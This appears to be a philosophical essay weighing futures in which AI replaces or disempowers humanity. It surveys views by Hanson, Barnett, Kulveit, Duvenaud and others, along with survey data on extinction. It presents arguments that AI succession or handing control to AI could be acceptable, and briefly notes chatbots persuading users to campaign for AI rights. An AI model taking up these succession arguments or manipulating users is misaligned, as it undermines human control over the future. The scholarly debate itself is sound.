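The right to self-government doesn't extend to everything, either. Bales says humanity has largely been disenfranchised if AIs run the galaxy while people govern Earth. Yet the islanders would have no complaint if the mainland left their island alone and settled a distant continent. Someone who thinks humans ought to control the galaxy therefore needs a reason other than self-government.

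Peaceful replacement doesn't violate this right, since AI takes over only after people are gone. A community could also choose to hand its government to AI. It would then be choosing for its grandchildren too, who might have no way to reverse the decision.

It is also uncertain who belongs to the community. If AIs have interests that matter and live among us, they may be entitled to votes, and they could soon outnumber humans. Bales suggests that humans might then justly lose most of their influence. He adds that a just loss isn't necessarily desirable in advance, while people can still decide whether to create such AIs.

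### Most people have little power already

Millidge argues that the typical person has almost no influence even now. Her employer could easily replace her, and her purchases don't affect prices. Her vote almost never decides an election, and the politicians she votes for may break their promises. Algorithms she doesn't understand select much of what she watches. She had no say in whether smartphones would exist, and she has only a modest influence on what her own children believe.

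She is nevertheless reasonably happy, and finds meaning in her family, friends and hobbies. Millidge doubts it would matter much to her if AIs replaced the bankers, officials and engineers whose decisions already shape her life. She might be much better off, since AI could bring better medicine and perhaps better government. Like Bostrom and Shulman, he thinks humanity could keep a tiny share of the future and still be rich.

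This argument is persuasive about individuals but much weaker about people as a group. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 60% to 40%. No single voter made a difference, because the result would have been the same if any one of them had stayed at home. But together the voters decided the result. If an AI starts to ignore the ballots, the electorate loses all its control over the result, even though no single voter's influence has changed.

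The same is true of work. An employer who can replace one nurse with another still needs nurses, and has to pay enough to attract them. The typical worker benefits from that need even if she never joins a strike, and she would lose the benefit once the employer no longer needed workers.

Millidge accepts that losing control would be very bad for humanity considered as a unit. But he doubts that humanity has much control to lose, since governments seem helpless against technological change and each generation's values differ from the last. This is partly true but exaggerated, because people do steer civilisation, though badly and intermittently. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer has begun to recover.

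### What the aristocrats lost

Barnett draws the opposite lesson from Millidge's example of the aristocracy. In a comment on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, he agrees that humans will probably lose their dominance, but says this isn't necessarily bad if it happens peacefully. Aristocrats could have tried to hold back industry to protect their rank, but many of them probably gained from it as individuals, and some became industrialists themselves. In time they came to care more about other people's welfare than about the supremacy of their class. Barnett thinks people could learn to see sophisticated AIs the same way, and might even join them by uploading their minds.

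Another reader asked for statistics on how many aristocrats prospered, how many merely got by and how many were ruined. Nobody in the discussion supplied them. Some pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, while others mentioned the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. Barnett claims only that many aristocrats benefited, which is very likely true.

This again answers the individual version of the worry. He doesn't deny that the aristocracy lost power as a class, but suggests that the loss didn't matter. He is probably right about the aristocracy, because it mainly lost power over *other people*. A duke who could no longer rule his tenants could still vote and help govern his country, whereas the residents of comfortable dependence lose power over themselves.

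Barnett could reply that if AIs are people, humans who keep them under control would be ruling other people too. This is the best version of his analogy, and it gives humans a reason to share power with AIs and perhaps give them a large share of the universe. But it doesn't give humans a reason to accept having no power, which nobody would have thought fair to the aristocrats either.

One reader accused Barnett of capitulating in advance to whoever takes over, and asked whether he could have all of Barnett's belongings. People who change their values until they approve of their new rulers will be satisfied with any rulers, including bad ones. This objection isn't quite fair to Barnett, who approves of sophisticated AIs in particular because he thinks they will deserve moral consideration. But even if they do, it doesn't follow that they should be in charge, since children also deserve moral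 consideration and we don't let them govern.

### Handing over on purpose

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* uses children to make the opposite point. It suggests that humans who insisted on making important decisions would be like ten-year-olds compared with a well-aligned superintelligence. Humans are selfish, close-minded and often incompetent. An aligned AI could make better decisions on their behalf and help them get more of what they want, so not handing over control could be "a grave mistake".

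Individuals already give up control whenever they trust a surgeon or a pilot, and communities do so when, for example, a parliament lets an independent central bank set interest rates. In Sen's terms, they give up control over a decision to gain the power to get what they want. If AI government prevented millions of deaths a year, people would have to value self-government very highly to refuse it.

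So the argument applies to communities as well as individuals, but it supports only some ways of handing over control. A parliament that delegates control over interest rates can take it back, and ten-year-olds gain control of their lives as they grow up, but the residents of comfortable dependence might never regain control, however wise they became. A reversible handover would give people most of the benefits and keep them in charge in the sense that matters to Sparrow, since they could remove an AI that governed badly.

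A reversible handover has a drawback, because people might take back control for foolish reasons, such as to attack the aliens in Luck's story. Someone certain that the AI will always be wiser than people should prefer an irreversible one. But nobody can be sure of that before the handover, and it will be hard to check afterwards if people need the AI's help to understand what it is doing.

A right to take back control may also become useless if nobody keeps the skills to exercise it. After three generations, there might be no one left who has written a budget or run a hospital. Kulveit and colleagues describe a government in which people still vote and sit on oversight boards, but can't understand the systems that carry out their decisions. To keep the handover reversible, people would have to go on running some things themselves, even though the AI could run them better. Some patients might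 die as a result, and the death-and-suffering measure would count their deaths but not the value of preserving self-government.

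## What is lost if human culture ends or passes to machines?

Culture here includes everything people pass on by teaching and example, such as languages, sciences, religions, recipes and art. In comfortable dependence, it could fade even if voters could dismiss the AI government at any time. People might stop writing songs, for example, because machines wrote better ones. In peaceful replacement, culture either ends with the last humans or carries on among machines. By welfare-based measures, these outcomes are bad only if somebody's life goes worse, but several philosophers think that a culture, or humanity itself, can give us reasons that don't depend on welfare.

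### Wanting things to last

Someone who loves a folk song usually hopes that people will still sing it after her death. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks this hope is part of valuing something. Nebel (2021) explains in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that, on this view, people who value a thing see themselves as having reasons to cherish and preserve it. If the thing is worth valuing, they do have those reasons, even when something equally good could replace it. We can only be attached to things we are acquainted with, so nobody can yet be attached to the songs of the next century.

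Only people who value a thing have these reasons. Scheffler doesn't think we have to care about everything valuable, so children who grew up on machine-made music and never cared for folk songs would have no such reason to revive them.

In *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler asks how we would feel if we knew that everyone would die soon after our own natural deaths, or that no more children would ever be born. He expects much of what we do would then seem pointless. In a passage reprinted in Boston Review, he claims that humanity's disappearance threatens our ability to treat other things as far more important than our own deaths.

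In Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations*, a podcast conversation with Robin Hanson, the philosopher Agnes Callard says that the thought of universal infertility fills her with panic. But if each generation's life gets its meaning from the next, the last generation's life has none, and neither does any earlier generation's. She calls this a "pyramid scheme". Hanson replies that people would be sad but would carry on, like colonists on Mars who had seen an asteroid destroy the Earth. He thinks we can be glad to belong to a long human story without believing that nothing has value unless something comes later. His view is a more plausible account of what most people feel, and it avoids the problem Callard describes.

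Hanson also compares a civilisation of a billion people that lasts ten generations with one of a million people that lasts 10,000. Both contain ten billion lives. If the lives are equally good, the two civilisations rank equally on both the total view and the death-and-suffering measure, but Hanson says that people clearly prefer the longer one. That preference would be evidence that people value continuity for its own sake, but Hanson isn't sure he ever asked about it in a survey. Callard suspects that people simply like to imagine themselves far from the end.

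If Scheffler is right, the last generation in peaceful replacement might not be as happy as the test case stipulates. AI successors would help somewhat, since they could continue projects such as an unfinished mathematical proof, but they couldn't replace the great-grandchildren to whom a grandmother hoped to pass on her lullabies. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its final few generations. If so, a generation whose projects needed no human successors would have little reason to produce any.

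### A culture that is 10% better

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. He thought that valuable things give us a reason to keep them whether or not we are attached to them. He also thought we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to us, and not only for how much value it has. In his view, we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

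In one of Cohen's examples, which Nebel quotes, somebody happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen says this treats the first statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", as if it mattered only for the beauty it contained.

Suppose experts judge an AI culture to be 10% better than ours, and we can have it only by giving ours up. Anyone who wants as much value as possible should make the exchange. Cohen says we have a reason not to, but he doesn't say how strong it is. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes his bias as "non-absolute", and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes a draft in which Cohen declines to weigh it against other principles. We would keep our culture if we required a replacement to be at least 25% better, but give it up if we required only 5%.

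Requiring any fixed percentage improvement also has a strange consequence. Suppose our culture scores 100 and the AI can produce a series of cultures, each 10% better than the one before. If we insist on a 25% improvement and the AI offers only the next culture in the series, we refuse every time and keep our own. But if it offers the third one first, we accept, because it scores about 133. Cohen would probably say that he never meant his principle as a formula, but then we have to decide each case by judgement.

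It is also doubtful that anyone could measure a 10% difference. *The AI takeover* (2025), an essay on what people would lose if AI ran society, points out that we often can't rank works of art. If we can't say whether one novel is better than another, we can't say that one whole literature is 10% better than another, which weakens the case for an exchange.

In practice we could have AI songs without destroying human ones, so Cohen's principle would not apply. The danger is that AI songs would crowd out human ones. Someone who listens to music for an hour a day and fills that hour with AI songs has harmed nobody. But if everyone did the same, human songwriters would lose their audience and the old songs would survive only as files, without anybody having chosen to replace them.

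We may not need Cohen's principle to explain why we should keep our own culture. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who want the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's examples by valuing historical significance for its own sake. If our culture's history adds 15 points to its value, our culture beats the AI culture by 115 to 110. But this advantage would shrink as the AI culture acquired its own history.

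Nebel raises a more serious difficulty, which concerns things we have already lost. He imagines that All Souls, an Oxford college Cohen loved, becomes a Christian rock record label but could still change back. Cohen would surely want it to, but his principle favors keeping whatever valuable thing exists now, which is the record label. Similarly, the principle favors keeping human culture today over replacing it with a machine culture, but if that happened and people wanted to restore human culture a century later, it would favor keeping the machine culture.

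Nebel also points out that we have no reason to preserve a sandcastle for ever, even if we could. A culture isn't much like a statue or a sandcastle. We expect a language to change, and one that nobody was allowed to change would be dead in an important sense. Many people would still be sorry if a language disappeared.

Nebel's solution is to protect only things that can themselves be better or worse off. People clearly qualify, so we would have a strong reason not to replace them with happier AIs. It is much less clear that a culture, as opposed to its members, can be better or worse off. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, explains Cohen's bias by our attachment to things that are part of our lives and the pain of losing them. This version is the easiest to accept, but it makes the loss a matter of welfare again, and the pain would end when the last people attached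 to the old culture died.

### Humanity and its unfinished business

Humanity itself may be worth preserving, the way a natural wonder or a great painting is. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two reasons to ensure that humanity survives. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and sustaining it is the right response to that value.

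If humanity is valuable for its own sake, we can object to its peaceful replacement by AIs without counting the happiness of people who will never exist. A trillion happy AIs wouldn't make up for humanity's end, any more than a new painting makes up for a burnt one. This view also doesn't require creating as many people as possible, since a billion people could keep humanity going as well as a hundred billion.

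However, the same reasoning suggests that ten thousand people on a nature reserve would be enough, even if AI took everything else. Most people who worry about the loss of human culture want more than that. According to Finneron-Burns, Frick ends by asking what "survival of humanity" means, and the answer determines whether living in comfortable dependence would count as survival.

Jonathan Bennett once suggested that it would be a pity for humanity to end soon, with important business unfinished. Jonathan Knutzen has developed this idea into an argument that doesn't depend on how many good lives would follow. The argument counts against the two killings, but AIs could finish some of our business for us. A machine could discover how the universe began, if it matters only that somebody does, but it couldn't learn to live without war on our behalf if what matters is that humanity itself learns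 to.

S. J. Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek have also argued that even a unanimous decision to go extinct would wrong our forebears, who gave up their comfort, and sometimes their lives, for posterity. Ending humanity would make those sacrifices less valuable. This argument applies directly to peaceful replacement by machines, in which nobody alive has a complaint.

The argument applies best to people who worked for the distant future. A mother who went hungry in 1850 to feed her children got what she wanted if the children lived. Our ancestors also made sacrifices for gods we don't worship and empires we are glad to have lost. In the podcast, Hanson gives the example of a grocer whose family has kept the same shop for ten generations and whose children would rather write software. The children may owe their ancestors something, but they probably don't have to keep the shop.

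### When a way of life ends and the people survive

The Crow, who lived on the northern plains of North America, survived as a people but came close to losing their culture. They hunted buffalo and fought the Sioux and other neighbours for their hunting grounds. Warriors won honour by *counting coups*, for example by striking an armed enemy with a stick before trying to harm him. By the mid-1880s the buffalo were nearly gone and the Crow had moved to a reservation, where they could no longer go to war. Many years later their chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to a white friend but would say almost nothing about the reservation years. He explained that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened."

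Plenty Coups farmed, led his people and travelled to Washington to defend their land, yet he said that nothing happened after the buffalo went away. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear asks what he could have meant. Lear suggests that hunting and war had given Crow actions their point, so certain actions became impossible when hunting and war ended. A man could still wave a stick at somebody, but this would no longer be counting coups.

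Comfortable dependence on AI might affect science in a similar way. A student could still work out for herself why a star explodes, but her explanation would no longer count as a discovery.

The Crow also went through hunger, epidemics and the loss of most of their land, so much of what happened to them counts as bad when measured by death and suffering. Better food and medicine would have prevented much of that misery without restoring the way of life that Plenty Coups missed. A welfarist can count the end of that way of life as a loss to him and to everyone else who had learned to want it. It is harder to say what their great-grandchildren lost, if those descendants found other ways to be brave.

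States have also debated whether destroying a culture is a crime in itself. The lawyer Raphael Lemkin, who coined the word "genocide" in 1944, wanted it to cover attacks on a people's culture as well as killing. In 1947 the United Nations Secretariat drafted a convention that included acts such as banning a group's language and destroying its books and monuments. Denmark's delegate objected that putting gas chambers and the closing of libraries in the same treaty showed no sense of proportion. Pakistan's delegate replied that killing was often only a means to the real aim of destroying the culture. In October 1948, a General Assembly committee voted 25 to 16 to leave cultural genocide out of the Genocide Convention.

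The vote shows that most governments thought killing was much worse than destroying a culture, though they didn't necessarily consider cultures worthless. Some delegates said the subject belonged in agreements on human rights or minorities. Others had a motive to oppose it because their governments were trying to assimilate indigenous peoples.

The final text of the Genocide Convention still forbids forcibly transferring a group's children to another group. That can end a culture without killing anyone, because the children grow up with another people's language and customs. Children whose teachers and entertainers were all machines might grow up in a machine culture without leaving home. But their parents would have chosen it, and the Convention covers only acts intended to destroy a group.

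### Would AIs be our heirs?

Human culture might outlast humans if machines inherited it. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson argues that future AIs will be our descendants, not rivals from elsewhere. He uses "genes" to mean whatever in us shapes how our descendants behave, and says that most of these genes have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that because we are making AIs to share our world, we are giving them tendencies towards friendship, laughter, music and law, which they will pass on to the AIs they build.

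He compares people who fear AI to someone who wants to forbid space travel because people in space might one day outnumber people on Earth. He says this would be foolish because the people in space would be our descendants too. He adds that natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, however strange those descendants become. But the fact that natural selection favours something is no reason to want it. Natural selection would also favour a man who secretly fathered hundreds of children by deceiving fertility patients.

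A successor could inherit a culture by *copying* its content, *continuing* its practices or *caring* about what its people cared about, and could do any of these without the others. Medieval monks copied Roman poems about gods they thought false. At Ise in Japan, people continue a very old practice by rebuilding a shrine with new wood every 20 years. Teenagers who hate their parents' records and start a band copy very little, but they may care about music as much as their parents do.

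| Successor | Copies the content? | Continues the practices? | Cares about the same things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An archive of every human book and song, which nobody uses | Yes | No | No |
| AIs that write songs only to keep people quiet | Yes | Outwardly | No |
| AIs that love music and knowledge but have lost all of ours | No | Not ours | Yes |
| Humans a thousand years from now | In part | In part | Probably, in part |

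AIs that learn from human writing already copy a lot of its content, but it is much less certain that they will care about the same things. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Robin Hanson moves too quickly from claiming that we will train AIs to fit into our economy to claiming that they will share our values. In *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a discussion of Hanson's views, one reader says that children absorb their parents' values only because they have human brains. Another replies that imitation seems to be working for AIs so far, and that the important question is whether we can give them similar values, not whether they resemble children.

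*The AI takeover* gives reasons to expect an AI to keep some human practices and drop others. It would need science to protect itself from natural disasters, but it might not be curious about anything without practical use. With no people left to amuse, it might have no reason to make art. If it also had no respect for human taste, it could judge its work only by its own standards, and its approval would mean nothing. This problem would be less serious if there were many AIs, since they could criticize one another's work. *The AI takeover* also acknowledges that humans might lose interest in science themselves, perhaps because new discoveries had become too difficult.

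How much of our culture AIs would need to preserve depends on why we value it. Someone who agrees with Cohen will want them to keep our particular songs and customs. Someone who wants humanity's unfinished work completed may not mind if AIs forget our songs, as long as they care about the same questions. On Frick's view, even AIs that preserved our culture faithfully might not be enough, because humanity itself would be gone.

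### Value drift

Like Barnett, Hanson argues that our human descendants won't share our values either. He defended this view in recorded conversations with Katja Grace, an AI researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI. Lantz paraphrases both conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*.

Grace thought it would be bad if most of the future went to value systems that produced nothing she considers good. Hanson answered that human values, including those about religion and family, have already changed enormously and would keep changing without AI. When Grace suggested that deeper values such as happiness have changed less, he said that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do.

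Hanson then asked Grace what exactly she wanted to preserve. Someone might accept losing one song if people still liked hip hop, losing hip hop if they still liked music, and even losing music if they enjoyed something else that was complex and took skill. Hanson saw no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replied that we have a reason to preserve whatever we do value, which is close to Scheffler's view. She was also sure that something would be missing from a world where a process with no experiences made a number in a ledger go up, and she can be right about that without knowing exactly where to stop.

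Mowshowitz was less worried about human drift. He thought most people from the ancient world would come to approve of our world after the initial shock, and said he would mostly be fine with a galaxy that had the values of China in 2000 BC. He asked how bad our AI descendants would have to be before Hanson wished we had never made them. Hanson said they would have to be worse than humanity living on for a certain number of years and then dying out. He found such judgements hard, but said he would be disappointed by a universe that was the same everywhere. Both therefore accept that AI descendants could be bad enough to regret, and much of their disagreement is about how likely that is.

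Hanson is unusually relaxed about the end of biological humans. In answers published by Econlib (2016), he rated futures from 0 to 10. He gave a 2 to a future in which humans never built AI and eventually died out. A future that reached emulated human minds got a 5, or a 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year later. The blogger who had asked for the scores said this extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened. Hanson replied that a loss of 0.1 is huge if the whole future is worth a huge amount. That is true, but the extinction would still lower the future's score by only 2%.

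Carlsmith has the best reply to the argument from drift. If Hanson is right that future humans, left alone, would come to have values we would find horrifying even on reflection, that gives people who care about the future a reason to influence *human* values more, not to worry less about AIs.

Carlsmith points out that it proves little if we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Almost anyone is glad that the process that created them didn't create somebody with different values instead, and beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad too. A better question is whether the *Greeks* would be glad if they understood our reasons. If we could persuade Aristotle that slavery is wrong, abolishing it was an improvement by his own standards. Carlsmith is still uneasy about controlling what future people value, and thinks Hanson is right to raise the problem.

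The speed of change also matters. In another of the conversations Lantz paraphrases, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that people can accept a change of 1% in each generation, even if the changes eventually add up to something very different. At that rate, about 37% of today's values would remain after a hundred generations, or roughly 2,500 years. If AI compressed the same change into 25 years, people would have far fewer chances to notice and reverse a mistake, even though the end result would be the same.

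Keeping humans in charge doesn't guarantee that human culture will do well. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, a more recent interview by Faggella, Hanson warns that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once made its civilisations robust. So we should compare an AI heir with the culture humans are likely to have in a thousand years, not with the one we have today.

### A culture that doesn't need people

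David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, is more pessimistic than Hanson about where a machine culture would go. According to the summary of his August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, culture has historically helped humans flourish but may drift in anti-human directions once machines pass it to one another.

Ideas that are bad for the people who hold them often spread anyway, but until now an idea that left nobody to hold it has died out. The Shakers, an American religious group that forbids its members to have children, have shrunk from thousands of members to a handful because they could grow only by persuading outsiders to join. If machines could hold and spread ideas, the belief that humans should stop having children could keep spreading until there were no humans left.

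Duvenaud imagines a family living in luxury on a small plot of land after AI has taken over the economy. The rest of society comes to see them as "criminally decadent", because their land and energy could support millions of virtual beings that seem more deserving. By then the change in culture threatens people's lives, so the death-and-suffering measure would count it.

Hanson and Duvenaud both expect competition to shape machine culture. Hanson expects it to produce variety and to preserve some of what we started with, as old cities stay where their founders put them. Duvenaud thinks beings that want growth for its own sake are most likely to win. Neither has much evidence, since no culture has ever existed without people.

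Wiblin objected that if some things are good regardless of what anyone thinks, machines might create a wonderful future that no human would have endorsed. Duvenaud answered that this is possible but would be a strange accident, and that humans should stay in control so they can decide. This is a good answer to someone who expects machines to succeed by luck, but not to someone who thinks humans would choose worse than the machines.

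Hanson's view that AIs are our children may also be spreading because it reassures people who build AI. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, examines why people come to see AI succession as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but also want to think of themselves as good. If AIs are our children and their rise is progress, the people who build them can see themselves as heroes. Kulveit thinks ideas that relieve this kind of tension will spread whether or not they are true.

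Kulveit says he is setting aside whether these ideas are true, so his explanation doesn't refute them. The same kind of explanation also applies to the opposite view, because people have obvious motives for believing that humanity is irreplaceable. We still have to assess the arguments for each view.

In an appendix, Kulveit raises objections to the case for letting AI succeed humanity. He says that advocates often defend the claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then act as if they had shown that the likely forms are good. He also warns that machines may become more persuasive without becoming wiser, pointing to chatbots that have already persuaded users to campaign for AI rights. Because most people want their own children to inherit the world, he expects that succession would in practice require force or trickery.

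The comparison with children doesn't justify an AI replacing us by force. In many countries a murderer can't inherit from the victim, and an AI that killed everyone would have no better claim to be our heir, even if it knew every song we ever wrote. The comparison is much more persuasive if AI replaces us peacefully and nobody kills or tricks anyone.

Kulveit thinks that individuals and societies could become much wiser than they are now, and that a wiser humanity might reasonably choose to hand over the world to machines. If we do so before then, he says, we risk destroying things whose value we don't yet understand. If the machines turn out not to care about what we left them, there may be nobody left who wants to recover what was lost.

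## What do people say when asked to compare such futures?

Arguments about extinction often rely on claims about what most people think. Parfit, for example, predicted that most people would disagree with him and think that killing the first 99% of humanity is worse than killing the last 1%. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this prediction on members of the public in Britain and the United States in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019).

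### The first 80% and the last 20%

Participants were given three outcomes to rank from best to worst, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. Most participants gave the expected order, with no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether losing the first 80% was worse than losing the last 20%. They counted anyone who said losing the last 20% was worse as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

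Parfit was right about most people. Only 23% of the British participants who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. Other groups read altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and in another, it made people sterile without killing anybody. A third included a reminder to think about the long-term consequences. In the fourth, humanity would go on to a very long future without war, crime or depression if it survived.

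The researchers repeated all five versions in the United States. They also gave two of them to Oxford students and to people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | Existential risk reducers (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
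| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages leave out anyone who didn't rank the outcomes as expected, which was between 8% and 34% of each group.

Someone can think the end of humanity is a great loss in itself and still not count as finding extinction uniquely bad, so the top row doesn't show that most people judge extinction by its deaths alone. Suppose she assigns one unit of badness to each percentage point of the population killed, and *L* units to the end of humanity. Losing the first 80% then scores 80, and losing the last 20% scores 20 + *L*. She counts as finding extinction uniquely bad only if *L* is more than 60. If she thinks the end of humanity is as bad as killing half the people on Earth, *L* is 50 and the last 20% scores 70, so the study groups her with people who think the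 end of humanity adds nothing to the badness of the deaths.

An equivalence theorist who only counts deaths should say that losing the last 20% is a quarter as bad as losing the first 80%. A better test of that view would have been to ask whether losing the last 20% is more than a quarter as bad.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term unless reminded of it. Telling participants that humanity could have a long future and that extinction would end it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, but this is a fairly strong hint about what to consider. A reminder that nobody would be left to miss the future might have moved people the other way, but the experiment didn't include one.

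The version with the very good future also changed several things at once. Participants read that humanity was certain to recover if 80% died, and that extinction would destroy "all of human knowledge and culture". They may have been responding to the happy lives, the guaranteed recovery or the lost culture, so the result doesn't show that most people accept the total view.

The sterility version comes closest to peaceful replacement, because nobody dies early. In Britain it doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, but in the United States the increase was small and could be chance. In the two countries combined, the share rose from 22% to 39%. So more people probably notice the loss of the future when there are no deaths to think about. Most still thought it was worse for the first 80% to become sterile than for the last 20%.

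There are also important differences between sterility and peaceful replacement. If everyone were sterile, millions of people who wanted children would be miserable, and the last generation would have nobody to look after it. In peaceful replacement, people choose not to have children, and machines can care for the last generation. None of the versions mentioned any successors, so participants presumably imagined a world with no one in humanity's place.

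### Progress, duty and pain

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked more directly why extinction would be bad. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% of people said it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next hundred years. Most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good.

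American participants rated a list of possible reasons and most strongly endorsed that extinction would destroy all human progress, that it would break a duty to protect future generations, and that it would cause pain to the people dying. The death-and-suffering measure includes only the pain. These ratings are better evidence against the measure than the comparison between 80% and 100%, although it is easier to agree with a reason on a list than to think of it unprompted.

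Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered extinction bad even without suffering. That counts against the view that only suffering matters, though not against a measure that includes early deaths, because a painless extinction can still kill everyone.

How much priority people gave to reducing the risk of extinction depended heavily on the question. In one American sample, 63% agreed that it should be society's "very highest priority". When another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

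The researchers tried to change these priorities. They asked some people how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, and then asked the same question about all of humanity. Thinking about the city first lowered the median answer for humanity from 20% to 9.5%. But it did not clearly change how participants chose between spending on extinction risks and spending on things like schools and hospitals, and neither did a 10- to 15-minute lesson on multiplying the probability of a disaster by how bad it would be.

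Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Yet the control group in the city experiment slightly favoured preventing extinction (0.54 on a scale from −3 to 3), while the control group in the lesson experiment slightly favoured present problems (−0.68). Both groups were Americans recruited through the same website, two months apart. Perhaps they differed because everyone in the city experiment had just read about a risk that would kill the entire world population. If so, a short description can change people's priorities even when a lesson in probability doesn't.

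### How much happiness makes up for torture?

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 474 Americans to imagine a world of extreme happiness, like falling in love, and extreme unhappiness, like being tortured. For some participants, each of the world's 1,000 people was always happy or always unhappy. For others, everyone experienced both. On average, the first group said about 75% of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not, and the second group said people would have to be happy about 75% of the time.

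If love and torture were equally intense, this would mean that suffering counts about three times as much as happiness. But torture is probably much more intense than love. In a later study, the researchers told 278 people that the good and bad experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average answer fell to about 61%, which implies that suffering counts about one and a half times as much as happiness. The most common answer was 51%, which is the answer someone would give if they weighed happiness and suffering equally.

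These weights are far too low to support the stricter negative views. Even the AI civilisation with one tormented mind in a thousand ranked above comfortable dependence unless suffering counted at least 8.75 times as much as happiness.

However, we shouldn't treat these answers as precise weights. In another study, 356 people used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss. A mildly happy person was at about +1. If we add up the scores, a world of mildly happy people and people in extreme suffering has a positive total only if more than 99% of them are happy. Participants said 82% was enough. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, about 1% would have been enough, but participants asked for 62%. They seem to have thought mostly about how many people were happy and only a little about how intense the happiness or suffering was.

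*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry from these studies to the World Happiness Report, an international comparison of how people rate their lives, and concludes that the world's total welfare is negative. Survey results alone can't support that conclusion, because even if we knew exactly how much extra weight the public gives to suffering, we would still need a reason to think the public is right. Many of the people counted in this negative total are presumably glad to be alive.

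Caviola and colleagues also tested Narveson's claim that we should be "neutral about making happy people". They described a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and asked 157 Americans how adding another person would change it. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no change, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy person scored 3.08. Participants rated even adding someone with a neutral life as a slight improvement, at 4.23. A follow-up study also found that people think creating happy people is good and creating unhappy people is bad.

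The death-and-suffering measure implies that the happy person makes no difference, so most people seem to reject it here. The paper also cites a study by the economist Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Only 15% of participants thought the child's possible suffering was relevant to the decision but its possible happiness wasn't. Nearly 75% thought both were relevant.

It is less clear that people think adding a happy life is as good as adding a miserable one is bad. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that this symmetry appears only if we focus on one question in the survey. That question also used a coarse scale, so someone who thought one person made little difference to a world of a million might answer 5 for bliss and 3 for torment, even if she considered torment ten times as important.

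Some of the public's other judgements are hard to defend. Participants preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare. Their preference for the population with higher total welfare became stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

### A 10% chance of what?

Surveys of experts usually ask how likely a bad future is. An expert's answer can depend on what they think is bad, as well as on what they expect to happen.

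The best-known example comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its survey asks respondents for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports a median answer of 5% in the 2023 edition. The next edition dates from December 2024 but was published only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the median had risen to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The analysis covered 1,580 researchers, and only about 10% of those invited responded.

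Portfolio warns that this isn't the probability of extinction, because the question also includes disempowerment. Respondents can also interpret the word "similarly" differently. Suppose two researchers agree that there is a 2% chance that AI kills everyone and a 20% chance of comfortable dependence. One thinks comfortable dependence would be as severe as extinction, so she answers 22%. The other judges futures by deaths and suffering, so he answers 2%. The gap between their answers comes entirely from their values, though it could look like a large disagreement about the future.

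For the same reason, we can't tell why the median doubled. Researchers may have become more worried that AI will kill people or take control from them. They may also have become more likely to consider a loss of control a catastrophe.

The same question now appears in other studies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, so this is weak evidence of what the public thinks. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written, including earlier polls. He didn't ask whether anybody would die, but he did ask for the most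 likely cause, and 88% of the answers named a loss of control over AI.

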